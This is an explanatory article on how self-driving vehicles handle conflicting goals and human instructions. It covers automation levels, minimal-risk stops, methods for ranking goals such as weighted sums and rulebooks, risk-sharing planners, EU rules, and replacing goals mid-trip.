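# Conflicting goals and human override in autonomous vehicles

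## Who can instruct a self-driving vehicle, and which goals can conflict?

A self-driving vehicle is a car, truck or bus that a computer system can drive on public roads with nobody steering or braking. Companies already run them as taxis in several cities, and in June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first worldwide rules for them. The main test is whether the system drives at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

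Besides avoiding collisions, a competent human driver takes her passengers where they want to go, follows traffic law, pulls over when someone feels ill, and obeys a police officer who waves her through a red light. These aims are compatible most of the time, but difficulties arise when they conflict, or when two people with some claim to be obeyed ask for different things.

### What an automated driving system does

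Engineers call the computer system an automated driving system (ADS), meaning the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is active. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the vocabulary that most of the field uses, includes steering, braking, watching the road and choosing manoeuvres in the driving task, but excludes trip planning, such as choosing the timing and destination. A passenger can therefore pick a new destination without taking over any of the driving, but deciding to change lanes is part of the system's task.

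*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual self-driving design as four steps in sequence. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into objects such as a cyclist, a kerb or a red light. Prediction estimates where the moving objects will go. Planning computes a path that avoids them and obeys traffic law, and control follows that path using the steering, motor and brakes. Some newer designs merge several steps into one learned model.

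A destination typed into an app arrives as data in a form that the software expects. When a police officer raises a palm, the system receives camera images and must pick out a person, then a gesture, and then recognize that the person has the authority to stop traffic. Tandon and colleagues point out that the standard chain has no explicit place for human instructions like the officer's.

The duties of a person on board depend on the kind of automation in use. With driver assistance (Levels 1 and 2 on the SAE scale, which runs from 0 to 5), the car may steer, brake and accelerate, but the person in the driving seat is still driving and must watch the road throughout. Under the UN rules on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, only an automated driving system (ADS) may let the driver disengage from the task. At Level 3, the ADS drives in limited conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam.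 The person becomes a fallback user, who may look away from the road but must resume driving when the system issues a takeover request. A Level 4 vehicle, such as a robotaxi, needs no fallback user as long as it stays within its limits. A Level 5 vehicle would have no such limits. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's summary, the UN rules of 2026 also distinguish features that need a fallback user from those that do not.

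These levels describe the feature in use at a given moment, and one car may have features at several levels, so the person in the front seat can go from driver to fallback user to passenger on a single trip without changing seats. The feature's design determines that person's role, regardless of what they do. For example, a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on is still the driver.

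A Level 3 or Level 4 system is limited to its operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its makers designed it to drive. A robotaxi's ODD might be the streets of one city in any weather except snow.

### Why the usual fallback is a stop

When an ADS cannot continue the trip safely, it seeks a minimal risk condition. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), a standard for the manoeuvre used to reach this condition, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. (The term in the UN rules of 2026 is "mitigated risk condition".) ISO gives three typical triggers: a part of the vehicle or the ADS fails, the vehicle is about to leave its ODD, or a fallback user ignores a takeover request. A short wait within the ODD does not count as a minimal risk condition. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the ADS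 cannot return to normal driving automatically.

Stopping is favored partly because a stationary vehicle will not run into anything, and partly because a damaged vehicle needs few working systems to stop. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry working paper from the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, distinguishes parking outside the traffic lanes from stopping in the vehicle's current path. To park, a vehicle needs working steering, brakes, propulsion and object detection. A controlled stop in its path may still be possible after an axle breaks or the sensors give conflicting readings. The consortium therefore recommended that every vehicle with an automated driving system keep the ability to make a controlled stop at all times. For instance, a car that can travel at 120 km/h should hold enough power in reserve to brake from that speed to a standstill. Stopping also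 suits robotaxis because there may be nobody on board to take the wheel.

ISO treats the stop as a last resort and asks for the safest achievable stop, which may not be the quickest. It accepts that the manoeuvre may break traffic rules, for example by leaving the vehicle in a live lane. Yet Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN regulation makes compliance with traffic rules a general duty of an ADS. Goals can therefore conflict even in the standard fallback, where lowering the risk of a crash takes priority over strict compliance with traffic rules.

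It is disputed whether stopping in a live lane should count as "minimal risk". An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes a vehicle that hits a deer, loses critical sensors and stops where it is because it can no longer tell whether the way to the hard shoulder is clear. That may be the best the damaged system can do, but one with better backup sensors would have reached the shoulder. The essay proposes holding the driving system to that higher standard, so that it should stop outside the traffic lanes unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it. Without this requirement, the essay argues, Level 3 and Level 4 could not be told apart, because any system that managed to stop somewhere would have reached its own "minimal risk condition" and so would qualify as Level 4.

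The argument is good, but the drafters of the UN rules seem to have preferred flexibility. The proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls for a full stop with the parking brake on, and lists stopping in the lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking space as possible end states. This guidance assumes that other traffic can get past the stopped vehicle, but an ambulance in a narrow street may not be able to.

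### Who gives instructions, and what they know

An ADS monitors every side of the vehicle at once, without fatigue. The information it lacks is mostly about people, such as why someone is travelling, what has just happened in the back seat, or who is in charge at the scene of an accident. Six groups of people may have this information and want the vehicle to act on it.

| Who | What they may know that the vehicle does not | What they can ask for |
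|---|---|---|
| Passenger | A fire, an illness or a threat in the cabin; where they really need to go; that building equipment blocks the wheelchair ramp at the kerb | A new destination, a stop, a different place to get in or out |
| Driver or fallback user | A strange noise or vibration; the purpose of the trip; whether they are fit to drive | A new destination, a stop, direct control |
| Remote operator | What an ambiguous object in the camera image is; what colleagues report from elsewhere | That the vehicle take advice or, with remote driving, accept direct control |
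| Fleet company | A storm, a road closure or a software fault that affects many vehicles at once | A new destination, a return to the depot, withdrawal from service |
| First responders (police, firefighters, ambulance crews) | Where the injured are; which way the next ambulance will come; how long the road will stay shut | That the vehicle stop, move away, pass a red light or use another lane |
| Road workers and traffic guards | Today's lane layout; when a digger is about to reverse | That the vehicle wait, go, or follow a temporary lane |

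The formal powers of these people differ more than the table suggests. In the SAE table of roles, which Simmons & Simmons' *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces, a fallback user decides whether and how to reach a minimal risk condition, and becomes the driver on asking the system to disengage. A passenger in a driverless vehicle does not have these powers. ISO/SAE state that on-board passengers in driverless operation "are neither drivers nor fallback-ready users", and this applies even to someone in the front seat. The fleet company, which the same vocabulary calls the dispatching entity, checks that the vehicle is ready and switches the ADS on at the start of service and off at the end. A company employee in an office can therefore have more formal control over a robotaxi than the person inside it.

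First responders and road workers fall outside these definitions because they are neither users nor operators of the vehicle. Their authority comes from the law and from the situation on the road. Police officers may overrule traffic signals, stop vehicles in the middle of a junction, or send them down a lane that is normally closed to them.

People can be wrong about what they claim to know, or lie about it. A passenger may mistake normal braking for a fault, and someone could put on a reflective vest to pose as a road worker.

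### Four kinds of instruction

The type of request matters as well as who makes it. When someone changes the destination, the system computes a new route and drives it under the same rules as before. If the new destination is outside the ODD, the vehicle has to decline or offer a place nearby, but the request still doesn't dispute how the vehicle steers or brakes.

A request to stop affects more of the system's own work, because someone must decide where to stop and how quickly. The consortium paper discusses a button that lets a ride-hailing passenger demand an immediate stop. It lists a fire in the cabin, the threat of violence from another passenger and a danger outside as reasons a passenger might have. The paper does not count the resulting stop as a minimal risk condition. Nothing in the vehicle has failed, and the reason for stopping may be something only the passenger has seen.

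Some instructions give the vehicle information or advice but leave it in control of its motion. For example, a person might tell it that the object ahead is an empty cardboard box, or suggest a path around a parked lorry. The industry calls this remote assistance when a distant employee provides it. Tandon and colleagues report that one robotaxi company told US lawmakers that its remote staff advise the vehicle only on request and do not "control, steer, or drive" it.

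Direct control means that a person steers or brakes. A fallback user does this after a takeover request. A remote driver does it with camera views, a wheel and pedals, over a network that adds delay. Police officers sometimes do it by getting into a stranded robotaxi and moving it. In each case, the person's decisions, including mistaken ones, replace the vehicle's from moment to moment.

A police officer's hand signals fit this scheme badly. An officer who waves a car through a red light does not steer it, so the signal is not direct control. The signal conveys that the ordinary rule is suspended at this junction for now, but it also has an authority that a remote assistant's advice lacks. A vehicle that treated the signal as just another piece of evidence would fail to account for that authority.

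### Three sources of conflict

Some conflicts arise from contradictory instructions. For example, a passenger may ask the car to stop at a hotel's door while an officer outside waves all traffic on. Even if the vehicle can interpret and follow either instruction, it must still determine whose instruction prevails, and over what. The officer's authority covers the street in front of the hotel, but the passenger may still choose where to get out further on.

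Other conflicts arise without any instruction. Suppose a tree has fallen across one lane of a narrow road with a solid centre line. The vehicle can cross the line and break a traffic rule, or wait behind the tree, hold up the cars behind it and arrive late. Even with perfect sensors and clear instructions, neither option would satisfy every goal. Resolving the conflict requires ranking the goals, and engineers have developed formal methods for specifying a ranking.

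The remaining source is uncertainty about the facts. A man in a reflective vest stands at the roadside and lifts his arm. The vehicle should stop if he is directing traffic around roadworks, but drive on if he is waving to a friend. Its goals agree in both cases, but it does not know which case it is in. A priority order is of limited help because it ranks the possible mistakes by severity without establishing whether the man is directing traffic. The vehicle can slow down to gain time, look for cones and signs, or ask a remote operator. Tandon and colleagues recommend that systems produce separate confidence estimates for a gesture's meaning and for the person's right to give it, and that the planning step use both.

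A real incident may involve all three at once, and the same behaviour can have different causes. A robotaxi that stands still in front of a fire engine may have failed to recognise the firefighter's signal, or it may have recognised the signal but given priority to a rule against mounting the kerb. Better cameras might fix the first fault but would not fix the second.

Public debate has often focused on another kind of case, the unavoidable crash. In versions of the philosophers' trolley problem, a vehicle is bound to hit somebody and has to choose whom. This is an extreme example of goals that no manoeuvre can satisfy together, and it requires an unusual combination of circumstances. A collision must be certain, but the vehicle must still have enough control to choose whom to hit and enough information to predict who would be hurt in each case. In *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*,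 Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues review ten problem areas in the field and give the trolley problem one subsection in one of them.

Tandon and colleagues list eleven incidents, including robotaxis that stood in traffic lanes, a car that drove away from police officers during a stop, and vehicles that drove through emergency scenes into downed power lines. In another, a human driver struck a pedestrian, who was then dragged under a driverless car. None of the entries describes a choice between victims. They were looking for failures in stopping and in interacting with people, and they call their list a small sample, so it can't show how often trolley-type dilemmas occur. Still, a vehicle that can't handle a fallen tree or a firefighter's signal will face that problem far more often than a choice of whom to hit.

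## How can a vehicle rank goals that cannot all be met?

A parked truck can cause the same difficulty as the fallen tree. Suppose a driverless car is taking a sick passenger to hospital on a two-lane road with a solid centre line, and a delivery truck has stopped in its lane. The car can wait for the truck to leave, cross the line and pass slowly, or cross it and pass fast. The planning software predicts the outcome of each option and scores it on three goals. The scores here are invented, and lower is better.

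| Option | Collision risk | Seconds over the solid line | Seconds of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 0 | 240 |
| Pass slowly | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| Pass fast | 4 | 2 | 10 |

No option scores best on all three goals. Even passing fast, the riskiest option, has an advantage over passing slowly, since the car spends a second less on the wrong side of the road. The software therefore needs a way to combine the scores. Engineers have proposed weighted sums, strict orders and a looser kind of order called a rulebook, and the choice among them changes what the car does.

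### Weighted sums

The simplest procedure multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

cost = (w₁ × risk) + (w₂ × seconds over the line) + (w₃ × seconds of delay)

The car then takes the option with the lowest cost. With weights of 10, 5 and 0.1, waiting costs 10 + 0 + 24 = 34, passing slowly costs 10 + 15 + 2 = 27, and passing fast costs 40 + 10 + 1 = 51, so the car passes slowly. Working planners use sums of this kind. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) uses a planner that adds four weighted costs, for path length, smoothness, clearance from obstacles and traffic rules.

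The weights determine how much delay the car trades for risk. At 10 for risk and 0.1 for delay, the car will accept one more point of risk only if doing so saves more than 100 seconds, other things being equal. Suppose an engineer raises the weight on delay to 5 for the sake of the sick passenger. One point of risk is then equivalent to two seconds of delay. The weighted totals are 1,210 for waiting, 125 for passing slowly and 100 for passing fast, so the car passes fast and quadruples its collision risk to save ten seconds.

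With these three options, the car waits if the weight on delay is below about 0.07, passes slowly if it is between 0.07 and 2.5, and passes fast if it is above 2.5. An engineer looking at the formula would have no reason to suspect that 2.5 mattered. The car will also apply the same weights in situations that nobody had in mind when choosing them, such as a delay of an hour. If delay has any weight, a long enough delay will justify any given amount of risk.

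A vehicle has to trade some safety for time, because a car that refused every avoidable risk would never drive. Weighted sums are awkward because they set no limit on that trade. They also make it hard to see how much of one goal the vehicle will give up for another, because a weight means little until someone works out its effect in a particular case.

### Strict orders

A strict order, also called a lexicographic order, works like alphabetical order. The software compares the options on the most important goal and keeps only the best. If several tie, it compares those on the next goal, and so on.

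If the software ranks collision risk first, time over the line second and delay third, it rules out passing fast, which has a risk of 4 while the other two options have a risk of 1. It then chooses waiting over passing slowly, because waiting puts the car over the line for no time and passing slowly does so for three seconds. The 240 seconds of delay don't affect the choice. If delay ranks above the line instead, the car passes slowly. Under either order, the car won't accept more collision risk to reduce delay, however sick the passenger is. A strict order is also easy to read and debate because it contains no weights.

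It has a serious fault, however. Two estimates of risk are almost never exactly equal, so the top goal would settle nearly every choice, and the ranking of the goals beneath it would hardly matter. Suppose a more precise estimate puts the risk of passing slowly at 1.01 instead of 1. The car will now wait under either order, and the passenger loses 220 seconds to avoid a hundredth of a point of risk.

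The obvious fix, treating small differences as ties, can make the ranking circular. Suppose the software compares options on delay whenever their risks differ by less than 0.5. Option A has a risk of 1.0 and a delay of 30 seconds, B has 1.4 and 20 seconds, and C has 1.8 and 10 seconds. B beats A on delay and C beats B on delay, but A beats C on risk because their difference of 0.8 is too large to ignore, so no option is best.

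A fixed threshold avoids the circle. If the software counts only risk above 2 points, for example, then A, B and C tie on risk and C wins on delay. In the truck example, the same threshold still rules out passing fast. But the cutoff is abrupt, since the software ignores a risk of 1.99 while a risk of 2.01 can decide the choice. Somebody also has to pick the threshold, which is itself a value judgement. A public authority might still find it easier to debate how much risk is acceptable than how many seconds a point of risk is worth.

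### Rulebooks

Weighted sums and strict orders both require every goal to be given a weight or a rank in advance. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) dropped that requirement in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They worked at nuTonomy, which was developing self-driving taxis, and said its cars used the method.

In a rulebook, each rule is a function that gives an outcome a violation score, with 0 for full compliance. An outcome includes the movements of the car and everyone else in the scene. The function has to be written carefully. If a speed-limit rule gave a score of 1 for any speeding at all, a car that had to exceed the limit briefly would have no reason to slow down again. Censi and colleagues recommend scoring how long the car exceeds the limit, perhaps multiplied by the excess speed. For an unavoidable collision with a person, they suggest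 scoring the kinetic energy that reaches the body, so that the car brakes as hard as it can even when it can't stop in time. A rulebook doesn't exclude any outcome completely, because sometimes every option is bad and the car still has to take the least bad one.

The rules have a priority order, but some pairs may have no ranking between them. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if it passes the following test:

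for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

In words, x may break a rule worse than y does, provided that x breaks some higher-ranked rule less than y does. When every rule ranks above or below every other, this test gives the strict order described above.

A rulebook for the parked truck could put collision risk at the top and leave the solid line and the delay unranked beneath it. Passing slowly is worse than passing fast on both lower rules (3 seconds against 2 on the line, and 20 against 10 on delay), but it beats passing fast because it carries less risk. Waiting also beats passing fast, because risk ranks above delay. Waiting and passing slowly carry equal risk, so the comparison depends on the lower rules. Waiting is worse on delay and passing slowly is worse on the line. Since those two rules are unranked, neither option beats the other,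 and both remain acceptable under the rulebook.

When a rulebook does not settle a choice, something else must decide. Censi and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a rulebook can set the important priorities and leave the rest to developers. They prove that developers can refine a rulebook in three ways without reversing any strict preference it already contains. Developers can rank two rules that had no ranking, merge rules of equal rank into a single score, or add a new rule below all the others. A government could therefore publish a short rulebook, and each company could complete it differently without contradicting it.

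For the truck, a company might rank the line and the delay equally and combine them using the earlier weights of 5 and 0.1. Waiting then scores 24 and passing slowly scores 17, so the car passes slowly. If an engineer later raises the weight on delay to 5, the car still passes slowly, because the comparison of risk has already removed the fast option. A strict order at the top with weights underneath therefore fixes the worst fault of the weighted sum. Trivial gains remain a problem at the top, although a rule can include a threshold. One of nuTonomy's clearance rules, for instance, gives a score of 0 to any path that stays beyond a set distance from an obstacle. The undecided choice could also be handed to a person, under a statement of which trade-offs the vehicle may settle alone (a value-aligned operational design domain, or VODD).

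Censi and colleagues ran their planner with different rulebooks for a test vehicle, a Renault Zoe. When the car had to pass a stationary vehicle, ranking clearance above lane keeping made it cross the lane boundary to leave more room. With the opposite ranking, it stayed in its lane and passed closer to the vehicle.

In another test, the car could not avoid a collision. The planner received false data in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second with limited braking. When all collisions counted equally, the planned path swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more room to brake and so lowered the speed at impact. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault ranked above avoiding those caused by others, the planned path stayed in lane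 and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed.

That ranking has some merit, since the driver in the opposite lane has done nothing wrong. But it puts fault first at any speed of impact, so a minor collision that is the car's fault would count as worse than a deadly one that isn't. This is the trivial-gain problem again, with injuries at stake, and here the higher-ranked rule protects the company from liability as well as other people from harm.

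It is unclear how well the method would work with a full set of traffic rules. In 2019 the company's software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals, divided into about a dozen priority groups. Each group would contain so many rules that developers would still have to settle many conflicts within groups by weights or some other tie-break.

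### Dividing the risk among people

The parked-truck example treats collision risk as a single number, but different people bear it. If the car passes fast, much of the added danger falls on an oncoming cyclist, who doesn't benefit from the passenger reaching the hospital sooner. A planner that counts only the risk to its own passengers will tend to shift danger onto others.

The best-known attempt to prevent this came from the Technical University of Munich, where Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp built a planner that estimates the risk to each road user separately (*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023). At every time step, the planner generates many candidate paths. For each path and each person, it multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. It estimates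 harm with a statistical model based on American crash records, using the masses and speeds of both parties and the angle and area of impact. The model treats pedestrians and cyclists separately from people in vehicles, and it leaves out age and sex.

The planner then sorts the paths into four levels of validity, partly by whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk. It may take a path above that limit only when no better level contains a path. The car therefore cannot make a risky overtake of two cyclists as long as it can stay behind them. Among fully valid paths, the planner adds up penalties for risk, comfort and progress, and picks the path with the lowest total. If no path is fully valid, it considers risk alone. The levels are thus strictly ordered, and a weighted sum ranks the paths within each level.

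The risk cost is itself a weighted sum:

J(risk) = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

J_B is the average risk across all road users. J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of people, so it rises as risk becomes more unequal. J_M reflects the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. J_R is a discount for people who helped create the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. The discount is never total, so the planner always gives some weight to each person's risk.

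The terms can conflict, as in this invented example. Suppose that on one path a cyclist bears 3 units of risk and the car's passenger bears 1. The average is 2 and the difference is 2, for a total of 4. On another path both bear 3 units, so the average is 3 and the difference is 0, for a total of 3. If the terms have equal weights and the worst possible harm is the same on both paths, the second path has the lower risk cost, although it makes the passenger worse off and doesn't help the cyclist. Philosophers call this levelling down. Few people would call the second path fairer in any sense that matters, though such a pair of paths may seldom arise, and costs for comfort and progress also count.

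Geisslinger and colleagues weighted all the principles equally and tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some written to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the vehicle's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, their planner gave people outside the vehicle much lower risks than the selfish planner did, with pedestrians and cyclists benefiting most. The vehicle's own risk was similar under both. Results for simulated accidents were broadly similar, except that the advantage for pedestrians and cyclists largely disappeared, which the researchers attribute to the small number of accidents and to errors in the risk model. The simulated road users did not react to the vehicle, so the tests did not include the discount for responsibility.

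The paper soon drew criticism, including from Kirchmair and Paulo in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues write in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) that the debate was about whether the planner takes some ethical principles out of context, and whether those principles can directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. Others have kept parts of the design. The planner in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), which learns by trial and error, has an "ethical" mode that uses only two of the terms, for average risk and for inequality.

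Another objection, from Tolksdorf and colleagues, is that the Munich planner works out everybody's risk only from what the vehicle itself can see. A driver who has the vehicle in her blind spot can't tell that it is about to cut in, so a manoeuvre that the planner rates as safe may be risky for her. This objection stands, but their other one, that the planner ignores differences in how badly each party would be hurt, seems unfair because its harm model includes both parties' masses and treats cyclists separately.

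Their planner estimates how predictable the vehicle is to each other road user, and balances risk from the vehicle's side against risk from theirs. They ran it in 683 simulated scenarios at junctions, at merging points and on an American highway. Compared with a planner that counted only the vehicle's side, the balanced version lowered the calculated risk for each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent and raised the vehicle's own by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. A version that counted only the others' side did worst overall, because it put so much risk on the vehicle. The balanced planner merged into a narrow gap when others could predict the vehicle well, and otherwise slowed down and took a wider one.

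These percentages do not measure injuries. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other road users' uncertainty by hand, at low, moderate or high, because models of what other people expect from a self-driving vehicle are still rudimentary. As in the Munich tests, the other vehicles didn't react. Both sets of results suggest that a vehicle can reduce the danger to others with a modest disadvantage to itself, though neither set comes from tests on real roads.

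### Everyday judgement behind a slow cyclist

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have focused on a lower-stakes conflict, in which a vehicle is stuck behind a cyclist where road markings forbid overtaking. They start from the idea of meaningful human control, which holds that an automated system should respond to the reasons of the people it affects.

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists in automated driving, twelve from universities and six from industry, for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. They began with general questions about what a vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre, then showed a video clip. In the clip, a vehicle taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist riding at half the vehicle's speed. Solid double yellow lines prohibit crossing,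 no legal place to pass is in sight, and the opposite lane is empty.

The researchers identified thirteen categories of reasons in the experts' answers, ranging from moral norms and long-term travel goals down to dealings with other road users and moment-to-moment control. The experts consistently put safety first. They were more flexible about traffic law, and they weighed efficiency, comfort and public acceptance against one another depending on the situation. The resulting framework ranks safety highest and lets a vehicle depart from the letter of the law, within limits, when strict compliance would defeat something more important and the departure is well justified.

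This resembles a rulebook that fixes one top priority and leaves much below it open. It summarizes how a small group of specialists reason. Most of them are based in the Netherlands, Britain or the United States, and the researchers found them through their own networks and referrals. The empty oncoming lane also makes breaking the rule seem low-risk. The interviews don't settle how much delay, or how clear a view of the road, would justify crossing the line.

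Two other Delft papers turn such reasons into numbers. In the supervision framework mentioned earlier, the software keeps a score between 0 and 1 for each of three people: a policymaker who wants the vehicle to stay in its lane, a cyclist who wants room and doesn't want a car following closely, and a driver who wants to avoid delay. The driver's score falls the longer the vehicle stays behind the cyclist. When a score drops below a set threshold, the vehicle replans its path. Suryana and colleagues report that, in simulation, this prompted replanning when the current path no longer matched those reasons.

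The companion method, in Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, ranks the new paths that result. It averages each person's score over the whole path, then combines the averages:

S(path) = B(w) × [w₁·S₁(path) + w₂·S₂(path) + w₃·S₃(path)]

Here w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights of the three people, and B(w) is a penalty for uneven weights that falls to zero if anyone has no weight. In the test, a cyclist rode at 5 km/h on a rural road with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. The vehicle could overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. With equal weights, the small-gap overtake scored highest and staying behind scored lowest.

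That result fits badly with the experts' view that safety comes first. The formula helps explain it. Staying behind displeases the driver, and in the model the cyclist also dislikes having a car behind her for long. A wide overtake takes the vehicle further over the line, which lowers the policymaker's score slightly. With distances in metres, a vehicle one metre over the line still scores about 0.82 on that measure. The small gap is a compromise in which other people's gains make up for the cyclist's loss of room. The penalty B(w) doesn't protect her. It depends only on the weights, so once those are fixed, it multiplies every path's score by the same number and can't change which path wins.

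Suryana and colleagues found that the winning path varied considerably with the weights. They present the method as a way to examine decisions, used on top of an existing planner, and it is useful for that. To choose a path, it also needs a further rule, such as a minimum score for the cyclist that no gain to others can offset. The supervision framework already includes such minimums in its mathematical statement of the problem.

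### Who sets the priorities, and what the law rules out

Every procedure described here depends on numbers or rankings that engineering can't supply. Geisslinger and colleagues left their weights and maximum acceptable risk unspecified, saying that these should come from a consensus among all road users. They also wanted to let individual users choose. These aims conflict because, as the same paper notes, passengers have a personal incentive to ride in vehicles that protect them no matter what, which puts other road users at risk. Censi and colleagues argue that priorities concerning safety and liability should be set in national or global regulation, after public discussion, rather than by engineers. *Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025), a review of Kirchmair and Paulo's later book on the subject, reports their conclusion that the public has to decide whom a vehicle should save, whether it wants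 to or not.

In its 2017 recommendations, the German transport ministry's ethics commission ruled out software that distinguishes between the possible victims of an unavoidable accident by personal features such as age or sex. It also rejected offsetting one victim against another, though it accepted general programming that reduces the number of injuries. Geisslinger and colleagues cite the German code to support balancing risks. Lowering everyone's average risk in advance does seem closer to that general programming than to selecting a victim, though the distinction becomes less clear in the last second before a crash.

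The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set binding rules for approving fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles. When a vehicle faces an unavoidable choice between risks to human life, its system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". The protection of human life outside the vehicle also "shall not be subordinated to the protection of human life inside". In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation to add detailed requirements for automated parking but left both clauses unchanged.

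The clause on people outside the vehicle forbids a manufacturer to put passengers first, but not to put them second. It would rule out the selfish planner of the Munich tests as a design for emergencies, but a planner that shifts some risk from cyclists to its own passengers appears to be lawful. Under the regulation, the vehicle's strategy for avoiding or softening a collision should also take account of how vulnerable the road users are, so treating a cyclist differently from a person in a car is presumably acceptable. It is less clear whether a vehicle may consider age. An old pedestrian is more likely than a young one to die from a given impact, so including age would make a model of vulnerability more accurate, but using it in a choice between lives looks like the weighting that the regulation prohibits.

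For less extreme conflicts, the regulation ranks only some of the goals. The system must give the highest priority to protecting human life, and it must comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates. The regulation makes no exception for urgent journeys. For the car behind the parked truck, this favours avoiding risk first, not crossing the solid line second, and avoiding delay last. The car would therefore wait, unless national law allows drivers to cross a solid line to get round an obstruction. Most of the Delft experts' flexibility would have to come from such exceptions.

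The manufacturer would also find it hard to defend the large weight on delay that makes the car pass fast, because it would expose people in the oncoming lane to more danger for the sake of someone inside. The clause on people outside the vehicle is one of the requirements for emergency manoeuvres, so it is debatable whether it covers an ordinary overtake on the way to hospital, but the reasoning behind it applies equally there.

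## How can a vehicle change its goals when an emergency begins during a trip?

If a passenger is already sick before a trip, someone can set the car's priorities before it leaves, but many emergencies begin on the way. A passenger bound for the airport may collapse on the motorway, or the car may hit somebody. The ranking of goals may still be right, with safety above traffic law and traffic law above delay, but the car's current goal, such as reaching the airport on time, no longer makes sense. The software has to replace that goal while the car is moving, often before anyone has confirmed what has happened.

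### Five steps for replacing a goal

A conventional planner receives a goal and works out how to reach it. Goal-driven autonomy, which Molineaux, Klenk and Aha described in 2010, gives the software a further job: it also manages the goals themselves, and can drop one or adopt another as circumstances change. Jones, Wray and Laird (2026), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, set out a similar process for conflicts that the designers did not foresee. It has five steps:

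1. Recognise that the situation is new, before acting on the existing rules.
2. Work out what kind of conflict it is.
3. Look for facts that might bear on it, including facts that the existing rules ignore.
4. Propose several courses of action, compare them and choose one.
5. Carry out the choice and check whether the conflict has gone.

If every option in step 4 looks poor, the software can go back to step 3 and look for more facts.

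Step 1 is hard because the software produces no error message when it applies the wrong rule. A robotaxi that carries an unconscious passenger to the airport has, by its own measures, completed a normal trip. The designers have to specify signs that make the software check for trouble, such as a passenger not answering a question.

For step 2, Jones and colleagues sort conflicts by their causes. The road examples in this table are invented.

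| Type of conflict | Cause | Road example |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasibility | Two rules directly contradict each other | One rule requires a stop at a spot where another forbids stopping |
| Incommensurability | The rules appeal to values that have no common unit | A cyclist's comfort against a passenger's punctuality |
| Resource contention | Two required actions compete for the same time or space | Two vehicles need the only gap on the hard shoulder |
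| Causal preclusion | Obeying one rule changes the situation so that nobody can obey the other | Staying on the motorway past the last exit for a hospital |
| Missing knowledge | The software lacks a fact | A passenger may be unconscious or asleep |
| Chance | Nobody can predict the outcome with certainty | Traffic may hold up the ambulance |

Identifying the type of conflict matters because the remedies differ. Designers can often find and settle the first two types in advance, for example with a rulebook. When a fact is missing, as with the man in the reflective vest, the vehicle should look more closely or ask someone. Jones and colleagues concentrate on the other four types, which arise when rules that are consistent on paper conflict in a particular situation.

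Jones and colleagues reviewed earlier systems that manage their own goals. None of these chose its method according to the type of conflict, and the researchers found none that reinterpreted a rule, for instance by treating a duty as something to weigh against other goals. They still consider these earlier systems a promising place to start.

### The sailor and the pirates

Jones and colleagues simulated an autonomous naval ship to find out what information a program would need at each step. In one scenario, the ship has urgent orders to return to base. When it is 20 nautical miles from port, the software receives information that a sailor has fallen overboard somewhere between 5 and 15 miles back. The ship has enough fuel to go back about 10 miles and still reach port safely, but the rescue itself takes more fuel and time, so the ship may have to abandon the search.

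The obvious method is a weighted trade-off between rescuing the sailor and getting home. Jones and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated cases with various weights and safety margins, and plotted successful rescues against successful returns. Beyond a bend in the curve, extra searching endangers many returns but adds few rescues. A policy tuned to the bend looks sensible, and its results don't depend much on the exact weights.

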